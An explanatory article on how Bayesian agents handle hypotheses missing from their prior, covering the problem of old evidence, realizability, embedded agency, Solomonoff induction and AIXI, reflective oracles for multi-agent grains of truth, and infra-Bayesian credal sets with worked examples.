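# Unconceived hypotheses and growing hypothesis spaces for AI agents

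## New theories and the assumption that the truth is already in the prior

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty by spreading probability over a set of possible ways the world might be, called its hypothesis space. The probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence are its prior. As evidence comes in, the agent moves probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it well and away from those that predicted it badly. Philosophers of science use this scheme to model how scientists weigh theories, and in much of the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) it is the ideal for a machine that learns. But the scheme has no step in which the agent thinks of a new hypothesis, so a theory missing from the hypothesis space at the start (an unconceived hypothesis) stays missing, however strong the evidence for it.

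The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *P(h)* is the prior, *P(e | h)* is the probability of the evidence if *h* is true, and *P(e)* is the agent's overall probability for the evidence. If *P(h)* is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so every later update also starts from zero.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders dishes in a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella with a paper strip. She considers two hypotheses, a careful kitchen where each dish has a 1% chance of infection and a careless one where the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. This result has a probability of 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless and one in ten billion if it is careful, so if she began at even odds, she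 should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But a sensible inspector would suspect the strips. If they are contaminated, every test comes out positive, and the five results have probability 1. If she had given contamination a prior of one in a thousand and split the rest evenly between the two kitchens, its probability would now be about 86%. With a prior of zero, it would stay at zero however many dishes she tested.

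The statistician Dennis Lindley advised assigning probabilities of zero and one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. This helps with hypotheses the agent has thought of and dismissed. But a hypothesis that nobody has formulated is missing from the model, which, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, effectively gives it a prior of zero.

### General relativity and the orbit of Mercury

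Philosophers met this difficulty in the history of science, where scientists commonly argue for a new theory from old facts, as Glymour (1980) observed in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. In 1915, for example, Einstein argued for the field equations of general relativity by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion (its closest point to the sun) advances in a way that the older theory could not account for. Astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier, but other physicists still found Einstein's argument very strong.

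In 1915 physicists already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, *e*, so *P(e)* was 1. Given general relativity, *T*, the probability of the anomaly was also 1. Bayes' rule then gives *P(T | e) = P(T)*, which means the anomaly does not support general relativity at all. Assuming physicists were slightly less than certain of the anomaly changes little. If *P(e)* is 0.99 and *T* entails *e*, the probability of *T* rises by a factor of 1/0.99, or about one percent.

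Most later writers have called this the problem of old evidence. A related problem, the problem of new theories, is how to set the prior *P(T)*, which the calculation took for granted. Before Einstein formulated general relativity in 1915, nobody had assigned it a probability. If the probabilities of the existing theories already summed to one, any probability given to general relativity had to come out of theirs, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how much to take or from which theories. Physicists also knew the evidence from Mercury by then, so a generous prior might already include credit for it, and updating on it afterwards would count it twice.

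Glymour went through the replies that a Bayesian might make. One is that an ideal Bayesian would never meet a novel theory, having had all of them from the start. He thought this beside the point, because Bayesian philosophers of science set out to explain how real scientists argue, and real scientists do meet novel theories. (The reply has more force for somebody designing an artificial agent, who can at least try to put every theory in at the beginning; the universal prior is the best-known attempt.)

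A more promising reply is to use the probability that one would have given the anomaly before anyone knew of it. This works well enough for a coin, since there is a definite moment before the flip. There was no such moment for Mercury's anomaly, because belief in it grew over some sixty years. Leverrier computed the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error until Doolittle reached virtually Newcomb's figure by a different method in 1912. There is therefore no particular reason to use any one probability from that period.

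Another suggestion is that physicists learned in 1915 that the new theory entails the old anomaly, and that this discovery raised their confidence in the theory. Glymour accepted this, though he doubted that bare entailment was the relation that mattered. However, the suggestion doesn't explain how a new theory becomes something to which the agent can assign a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that a modern version of it requires the agent to be able to assign probabilities to the theory, the evidence and the link between them already.

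In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman considered restricting Bayesianism to the periods of science between revolutions. He objected that if every redistribution of probability to make room for a new theory counts as a revolution, revolutions "occur with monotonous frequency" and Bayesianism has hardly anything left to cover. Aronowitz, who quotes this remark in *The Problem of New Theories*, separates two questions that older discussions ran together and that Bayes' rule doesn't answer. The first is how an agent should rearrange its probabilities once it has thought of a new theory. The second is whether thinking of the theory was itself a piece of learning, something an agent can do well or badly.

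### Realizability, and why an agent inside the world lacks it

The mathematical theory of Bayesian learning commonly avoids these problems by assuming realizability, which means that the prior gives the true environment, the process that generates the agent's observations, a probability above zero. (When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, each one has probability zero, and the prior must instead put some weight on every neighbourhood of the truth.) Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth, and it is harder to secure in their setting, where the environment contains other learning agents.

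*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that assumes realizability, meaning that the agent's prior gives the truth some probability. Under that assumption, the predictions of an agent that keeps to one policy come to match the events it observes, however small the prior on the truth was. Other classical theorems guarantee that, with probability one, the agent's probabilities concentrate on the true hypothesis. But *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) points out that this "probability one" is the agent's own, and that the truth has to be "already partially believed before it can become known". An agent whose prior omits the truth still expects to converge on it, and gives probability zero to the data on which it will fail.

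Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent in the real world cannot simply make its hypothesis space big enough to contain the truth. They contrast such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from his button presses to the pixels on his screen. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he learns by ruling games out. None of the games in his head has to include him, because he is not part of the game he is playing.

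Emmy is part of the world that she is trying to understand and change, so she is smaller than it, and a fully detailed model of it would not fit in her head. Such a model would also have to include a complete model of Emmy, as big as all of her, but her mind is only a part of her. She therefore cannot store even one complete hypothesis about the world, let alone a set of them that might include the true one. Demski and Garrabrant call agents in her position embedded agents, and any AI system that runs on physical hardware is one.

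Gelb similarly argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. Even when the rest of the world is simple, an agent may be unable to model the other agents in it. If one agent, Omega, has a perfect model of another, Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob.

Demski and Garrabrant note a way around this argument. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might have a short description, which a small agent could hold even if it could work out the consequences only very roughly. In a sense, the truth would then be in the agent's hypothesis space. But this would be of little use to the agent as a Bayesian, because Bayes' rule needs *P(e | h)*, and an agent that cannot compute what a hypothesis predicts cannot tell how far the evidence supports it.

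A reader of Gelb's article raised a related objection using an example from graph theory. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. Yet a learner who can choose the network can tell the two apart with one query, by submitting *n* points with every pair connected. The function returns *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. So a learner can find the true hypothesis without being able to simulate its hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician whose research programme the article introduces, granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible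 to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. Her claim is a judgment of plausibility rather than a theorem, but the graph example does not undermine it.

### What survives without realizability

One guarantee does not depend on the truth being in the prior at all. Score a predictor by its log loss: when something happens to which the predictor had given probability *p*, it loses log₂(1/*p*) bits. A prediction of one half costs one bit, and full confidence in what then happens costs nothing. A Bayesian agent predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. Write π(*h*) for the prior of *h*, and *h(e)* for the probability that *h* gives to the whole sequence of observations *e*. The mixture's probability for *e* is a sum over hypotheses, and one term of the sum is π(*h*)·*h(e)*, so the mixture's probability is at least that large.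 Taking logarithms,

$$\text{loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of } h + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

This holds for every hypothesis in the mixture and for any data. If *h* has a prior of one in a thousand, the agent will never fall more than about 10 bits behind *h*, however many observations it makes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts, which the agent trusts more whenever they predict better than it does.

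The bound only keeps the agent close to the best expert in its own collection, so the agent may still do badly if all the experts are poor. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong when an agent needs more than this bound. Its probabilities may oscillate forever. They may also be badly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events it gives a 70% probability do not happen 70% of the time. Its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and it may be wrong about latent variables (quantities it never observes directly) and about what causes what.

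A small example shows several of these faults at once. Suppose an agent observes flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 2/3 and that heads has probability 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so, starting from even odds, the odds are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, that difference wanders without limit in both directions. After 10,000 flips it is typically about 100 in one direction, which makes the agent almost certain of one false hypothesis, and at some later time the agent will be just as certain of the other. When it is this certain, it predicts heads with probability near 2/3 or near 1/3, although heads comes up half the time.

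Gelman and Shalizi give the general form. After *n* observations the weight on a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

$$p(\theta)\, e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)}$$

where *d*(θ) is the extra log loss per observation that θ suffers compared with the true process, and *d*\* is the smallest value of *d* that the hypothesis space allows. Probability therefore gathers on the hypotheses nearest the truth in this one sense, and where several are equally near it can alternate between them forever. The nearest hypothesis may still be wrong about the quantity that one cares about. The inspector with two hypotheses is wrong about a latent variable, the hygiene of the kitchen, and about a cause, since she blames the dishes for what the strips did.

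### A coin that never settles

The agent in the fair-coin case had only two hypotheses, but Gelb describes one with infinitely many. It assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely, so it predicts by Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for heads on the next flip after *k* heads in *n* flips. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the probability converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the hypothesis space.

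Now let the coin produce 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads on the next flip | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

The prediction swings between about 2/3 and about 1/3 forever. At the start of every run it favours the wrong side, and it takes longer to recover each time. In the run of 32 tails, the agent considers heads more likely for the first 11 flips, and in the run of 64 heads, it considers tails more likely for the first 21. More data does not help, because the only pattern to learn is in the order of the flips, which every hypothesis in the space treats as irrelevant.

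The agent's guarantee holds throughout. With a continuum of biases, its total log loss after *n* flips can exceed that of the best fixed bias in hindsight by at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, which is 6 bits after 63 flips. By then the agent has lost about 61 bits, and the best fixed bias would have lost about 58. Guessing one half every time would have lost 63. An agent that had included the doubling rule among its hypotheses, with a prior of one in a thousand, would have lost at most 10 bits in total over these flips and all later ones.

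### When no mixture will do

Sometimes a Bayesian cannot even predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the space. The bound above includes the term log₂(1/π(*h*)) for each hypothesis *h*. This term is finite only if *h* has a positive prior, and an uncountable set has too many members for all of them to have one. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proved that for some uncountable sets, every Bayesian mixture of the members, whatever its prior, falls behind the best member on some data by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of observations. Yet for these same sets, some other predictor has an average loss per observation that is, in the long run, as low as the best member's on any data.

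The construction starts from a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Each infinite sequence typical of this coin gets its own predictor, which treats the data as flips of the coin as long as they match its sequence and predicts the symbol 2 forever after the first mismatch. Each predictor loses about 0.92 bits per symbol on its own sequence, and simply predicting with the biased coin loses the same amount on every one of these sequences. A Bayesian mixture of the predictors also loses these 0.92 bits, because that is how its members predict. On typical sequences it loses at least another 0.92 bits per symbol, because its prior is spread over so many predictors, nearly all of which drop out as the data depart from their sequences. The total of at least 1.84 bits is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by giving the three symbols equal probability.

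The plain biased coin would work as a predictor, but it is not in the set and no mixture of the set's members reproduces it. Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining predictors appear to fail on the example too, so one has to look outside the set. The example is highly artificial, and it depends on the truth being out of reach. If some predictor's error vanishes whichever member of a set generates the data, then some Bayesian mixture of the members achieves the same. The example also needs an uncountable set. With a countable one, such as the set of all computer programs, every hypothesis can have a positive prior and the loss bound holds.

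## The view that a universal prior leaves no theory out

One way to handle new theories is to include every theory from the start. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to hypotheses with shorter programs. An agent with this universal prior would never have to add a computable theory to its hypothesis space, because the space would already contain them all.

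### How to build the prior

Take a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other computer. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and its output is a string of observations. Now feed it coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with *x*:

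$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, except those that merely extend a shorter program already counted. To find the probability that a given symbol comes next, the agent divides the probability of the sequence with that symbol added by the probability of the sequence so far. Programs whose output contradicts the observed sequence no longer count, and the rest keep their relative weights.

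Each of these programs makes definite predictions, but many theories give only probabilities, so a second construction mixes probabilistic hypotheses directly. It gives a hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity, while a typical random string of a million bits has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it.

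The obvious hypotheses to mix are the computable probability distributions, but no program can list exactly these, since no program can tell in general which other programs will keep producing output. The mathematician Leonid Levin got round this by enlarging the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next symbols may sum to less than one. The missing part is the chance that the program falls silent and never prints another symbol. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges on the right value, though the estimates never reveal how far they still have to rise. A program can list this larger class, and the mixture of all its members,

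$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

is itself a member. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

### Hutter's answer to old evidence and new theories

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that the universal prior solves the problems philosophers found in the case of Mercury. A theory's prior depends only on its complexity, not on when somebody thought of it, which rivals were around, or what astronomers had already observed. General relativity therefore had the same prior in 1815 as in 1915, and an agent can update it on Mercury's orbit without asking what physicists would have believed if they had not known about the anomaly.

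One might still suspect that a theorist has fitted the theory to the old evidence. Hutter replies that such fitting makes the theory longer, which lowers its prior probability. Suppose the evidence consists of 100 bits that look like noise. A theory with these bits written into it gives them probability 1, while a theory that treats them as coin flips gives them probability 2 to the power of −100. The first theory gains a factor of 2 to the power of 100 when the agent updates, but its program is about 100 bits longer, so its prior probability was lower by roughly the same factor. A theory that derives the bits from a principle it needed anyway keeps the whole gain.

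Finally, formulating a new theory takes no probability from the old ones, because the universal prior had already assigned the new theory its share before anyone formulated it. Hutter therefore concludes that, at least in theory, the agent never needs to update its hypothesis space.

The universal prior also fixes a fault in Laplace's rule, which treats every bias of a coin as equally likely. Applied to ravens, Laplace's rule gives a prior of zero to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. After *n* black ravens, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1) that the next *k* are all black, which falls towards zero as *k* grows. The agent therefore remains sure, however many black ravens it sees, that an endless supply would eventually include one of another colour. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, including exactly 1. In a simplified version that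 Hutter works out, with half the prior on "all black" and half spread evenly, "all black" reaches a probability of 99% after 98 black ravens.

The loss bound from the previous section shows how quickly such an agent would learn. If the shortest program for the true theory is 1,000 bits long, the theory's prior has 301 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Yet the agent's total loss never exceeds the theory's own by more than 1,000 bits. If the theory predicts with certainty, the agent can therefore give the actual observation a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. Hutter gives a similar bound for probabilistic theories. If the squared differences between the square roots of the agent's probabilities and the true ones are added up over all outcomes and all time, the expected total is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.

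The agent can also do much better than these totals suggest. Hutter imagines a camera that repeatedly returns the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows up to a million errors, but the first picture contains nearly all the information the agent needs, and another of Hutter's bounds shows that the agent makes few errors after seeing it.

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of every theory by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates between the two. But this amount can be arbitrarily large. Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can therefore be arbitrary, and suggests first giving the agent all existing scientific knowledge.

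### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. The argument applies to every predictor that a computer can run, and Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can build an infinite sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and add the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, or either bit if they are tied.

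The predictor never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that comes next, so its log loss is at least one bit every time. The sequence is computable because the recipe is a program, and a predictor that used the recipe would have no loss. Against Laplace's rule, with ties going to heads, the recipe produces alternating heads and tails, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot learn. A more sophisticated predictor would require a more complicated sequence, but such a sequence exists for every computable predictor, so no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

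This argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff and Levin's mixture, because the mixture isn't computable. Sterkenburg explains how this works using functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that are defined for every number. One could then define a new function whose value at *i* is one more than the value of the *i*-th function at *i*. This function would be computable but could not be on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes functions whose programs run forever on some numbers, since the new function can then be undefined at *i* when the *i*-th function is. Allowing semimeasures removes the contradiction for probability distributions in the same way, so the class can contain its own mixture.

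However, a prediction is a ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities. A program can approach both from below, but the ratio may go up or down as the estimates improve. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg has a simpler proof that generalises Putnam's. If a program could approach the predictions from below, we could use it to build a sequence by adding 1s until the program shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then adding a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and we assume that the predictor learns every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is also computable, but the predictor gives a probability below one half to infinitely many of its symbols, which contradicts this assumption.

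The predictions are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but the estimates may move in either direction and there is no general way to tell how close they are. Widening the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, does not help, because Putnam's argument also works against that class with the aid of an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer). Sterkenburg argued this at length in a 2018 dissertation, and concludes in the 2026 chapter that there can be no universal prediction method.

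Defenders of the universal prior usually treat it as an ideal to approximate. Getting an actual prediction requires stopping the calculation, and if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor with its own defeating sequence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

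In 2023, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders of universal priors face a dilemma. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that different universal priors converge on the same predictions if the data come from a computable source. Because universal priors are incomputable, defenders also recommend using a computable approximation. But two computable approximations need not converge with each other, so defenders can't give both replies at once.

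Any agent that can be built will therefore lack some computable hypotheses. How much this matters depends on where the data come from. An opponent with a copy of the agent's program has reason to produce a sequence designed to defeat its predictions, but there is no reason to expect the weather to follow such a sequence.

### The alien's black box

The universal prior also leaves out everything uncomputable. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posed a thought experiment in which aliens arrive with a black box and tell us that it solves the halting problem, meaning that it correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. People test the box on every case they can check, and it is always right. At some point a sensible person would begin to believe the aliens, but an agent with the universal prior never could, because no hypothesis in its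 space describes a box that is right about every program.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior need only match every computable reasoner. If human reasoning is computable, the mixture includes a program that predicts the box exactly as a person convinced by the aliens would. The agent's loss therefore exceeds the person's by at most the length of that program. A later writer on LessWrong, an internet forum, argued more generally that Solomonoff induction still works in an uncomputable universe. Hutter had already proved a version of this in 2007. For any computable predictor ρ and any true source of the data, computable or not, the universal mixture's expected loss exceeds that of ρ by at most *K*(ρ) bits. For example, if a coin has an uncomputable bias, the mixture still does as well as Laplace's rule to within a constant.

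The agent would predict Wei Dai's box extremely well. Suppose the agent asks the box, in a fixed order, whether each of a million programs eventually stops. Anyone who knew how many of them stop could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know that the others never will. That number takes about 20 bits to write down. A short program containing it can therefore reproduce all million answers, so the agent loses about 20 bits on them, plus a constant.

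But that program can't predict the next million answers, which need a new number. The agent keeps shifting its probability from one program to another, each a false account of the box, while "the box solves the halting problem" stays at zero. On this reply, then, the agent predicts well but never believes the right theory. That may be enough for someone who only wants forecasts, but a scientist who wants to know what the box *is* still wouldn't have the answer.

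### From prediction to action

In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI. AIXI keeps a universal mixture over environments, each of which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture, giving later rewards less weight and assuming that it will choose its later actions the same way.

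Accurate prediction is not enough, because it covers only the results of actions the agent takes. Suppose AIXI's prior gives a high weight to the hypothesis that opening a certain door would end all reward forever. AIXI then leaves the door shut, and the hypothesis never loses weight because it correctly predicts everything AIXI observes, even if opening the door would in fact bring a large reward. Researchers call this a dogmatic belief, and it can keep AIXI from exploring even when the true environment is in its hypothesis space.

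Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, rely on the theorem that such an agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every environment in its class. The theorem therefore assumes realizability. Hutter's result for uncomputable sources doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only prediction. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, still describe the guarantee of optimal action as applying to environments within the model class. They also warn that random exploration may incapacitate the agent. This is compatible with the theorem, because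 every policy is equally good once the agent can no longer affect anything.

### Worlds that contain other agents

Realizability fails for AIXI when its environment contains another AIXI. The environments in its hypothesis space are lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, so an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the space. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general difficulty in 1993. They showed that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

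Small classes are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One small class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set round and defect from then on, but switch to defecting forever if anybody defects earlier. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, which is also a strategy in the class. But the class leaves out nearly everything that a real opponent might do.

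Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work for large classes. If Alice's best strategy is missing from Bob's hypothesis space, Bob can add it, but this changes his beliefs and may change his best strategy to one Alice has not considered. She adds it, her own best strategy changes, and Bob has to start again.

The players also can't run each other's programs, because Alice's program would simulate Bob's, which would simulate Alice's, and neither would ever choose a move. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe another obstacle in *Reflective Oracles*: a program that could predict every program could predict itself and then do the opposite.

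Their solution is a reflective oracle. Programs can query it about whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than *p*, and that program may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

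In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used these oracles to define a class of environments that includes every computable one. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the central result that the best policy for a Bayesian agent over this class is computable with the oracle. The class therefore also contains environments with other Bayesian agents of equal power.

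Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. They supply the missing proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, the probability that players using Thompson sampling respond almost as well as possible to one another approaches 1. The strategies in both results are limit-computable.

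Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic strategy that always picks actions the randomising one plays with at least some minimum probability. The new class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle what the *t*-th program on a list would do and then does something else. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore differs from it in some round. This diagonal construction, which also defeats computable predictors, helps keep the class consistent.

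Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that model themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis is an entire universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can expect the copy to choose as it does, and so cooperate. They also construct a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture over programs that can consult the same oracle. When programs stop producing output, some probability is missing from their predictions. A reflective oracle may assign this probability arbitrarily, while the new oracle leaves it out, as Solomonoff's prior does. The drawback is that all agents must use the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

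Self-modelling can make dogmatic beliefs worse. An agent may take its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some beliefs of this kind would lead the agent to judge that following the policy is best.

The oracle is also a demanding assumption. Both solutions need all the agents to consult the same oracle, which in effect settles in advance how they will predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Because the oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate it with answers that eventually become correct, but the program's output doesn't show when that has happened. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical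 approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open whether the agents' predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly. These agents are also not smaller than their worlds in the way that Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents are, since each can consult an oracle about any program in its world, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

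## The infra-Bayesian view: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete description of that world, but it can still know true things about it. Someone who has learned that hot stoves burn can avoid touching them without understanding the weather. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that uses such partial hypotheses. It originated in a 2020 series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Alexander Appel (under the pen name Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy.

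### Hypotheses with gaps

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. Kosoy used an example like this in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over whole sequences, so it has to include probabilities for the odd bits, and these will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. Here the set contains every distribution that makes the even bits certain to be 0, whatever it implies about the odd ones. The true distribution is in the set even if the odd bits are the answers of the aliens' black box, which no program can compute. The agent doesn't have to write that distribution down, because it needs only the short rule that defines the set.

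If a Bayesian spread probability over the members of the set, their weighted average would again be a single distribution with definite predictions for the odd bits. An agent that has to calculate those predictions must again assume that the odd bits are computable. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore gives the members no weights, and its uncertainty about the odd bits is Knightian, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. The set is closed and convex (it contains its own limits and every average of its members). The philosopher Isaac Levi named such a set a credal set when it represents a belief.

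Without weights, the agent cannot calculate a single expected reward for a policy. Instead, it chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this worst-case rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the unknown urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets would then add up to $100 for each urn. If someone believes only that the probability of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on that urn has a worst-case value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

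Economists were using this rule long before 2020. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to apply it to agents that learn by acting. Such an agent has many credal sets as hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them. If the set *C*ᵢ has weight *w*ᵢ, the value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

The agent therefore averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only within each one.

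### A bet against Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares the two kinds of agent in a bet against Omega, a powerful predictor. In each round Omega asks one of two yes-no questions, and the player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. The answer to each question is yes with probability 1/2. A correct bet pays $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Omega is good at predicting both the correct answers and the player's bets.

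Bob is a Bayesian. He has a probability distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask, and he assumes that his own bet influences neither. Whatever the distribution is, when Omega asks a question, Bob will think that at least one of the two answers has a probability of 1/2 or more. Betting on that answer has an expected value of at least 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 dollars, so he bets. But Omega knows how he would answer each question. With probability 1/4 he would be right on both, and Omega has to let him win. With probability 3/4 he would be wrong on at least one, and Omega asks him that one. His expected result per round is

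$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=0.275-0.75=-0.475$$

His losses do not teach him what is wrong, because all his hypotheses share the assumption that Omega's choice is independent of his bet.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is the set of all the distributions that Bob might have had. Each one puts the answers to the questions at even odds, and the set allows any rule for which question Omega asks. Suppose she plans to say yes to both questions. In one of the distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, and she expects to lose 47.5 cents. The set contains a similar distribution for every other pair of answers she could plan to give. Refusing to bet gives zero under every distribution, so Ingrid refuses. Her set only has to include what Omega does, so she doesn't need a model of how Omega predicts her.

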